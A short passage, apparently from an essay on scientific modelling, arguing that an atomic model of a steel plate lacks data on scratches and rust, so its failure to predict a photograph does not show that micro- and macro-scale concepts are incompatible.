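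Even then, the atomic model would need to cover enough of the sample. A photograph of a steel plate shows scratches and patches of rust, but a model given data on only a few hundred atoms has no information about either. It would be in the same position as the ant on the mug, so its failure to predict the photograph wouldn't show that the concepts used at the two scales are incompatible.
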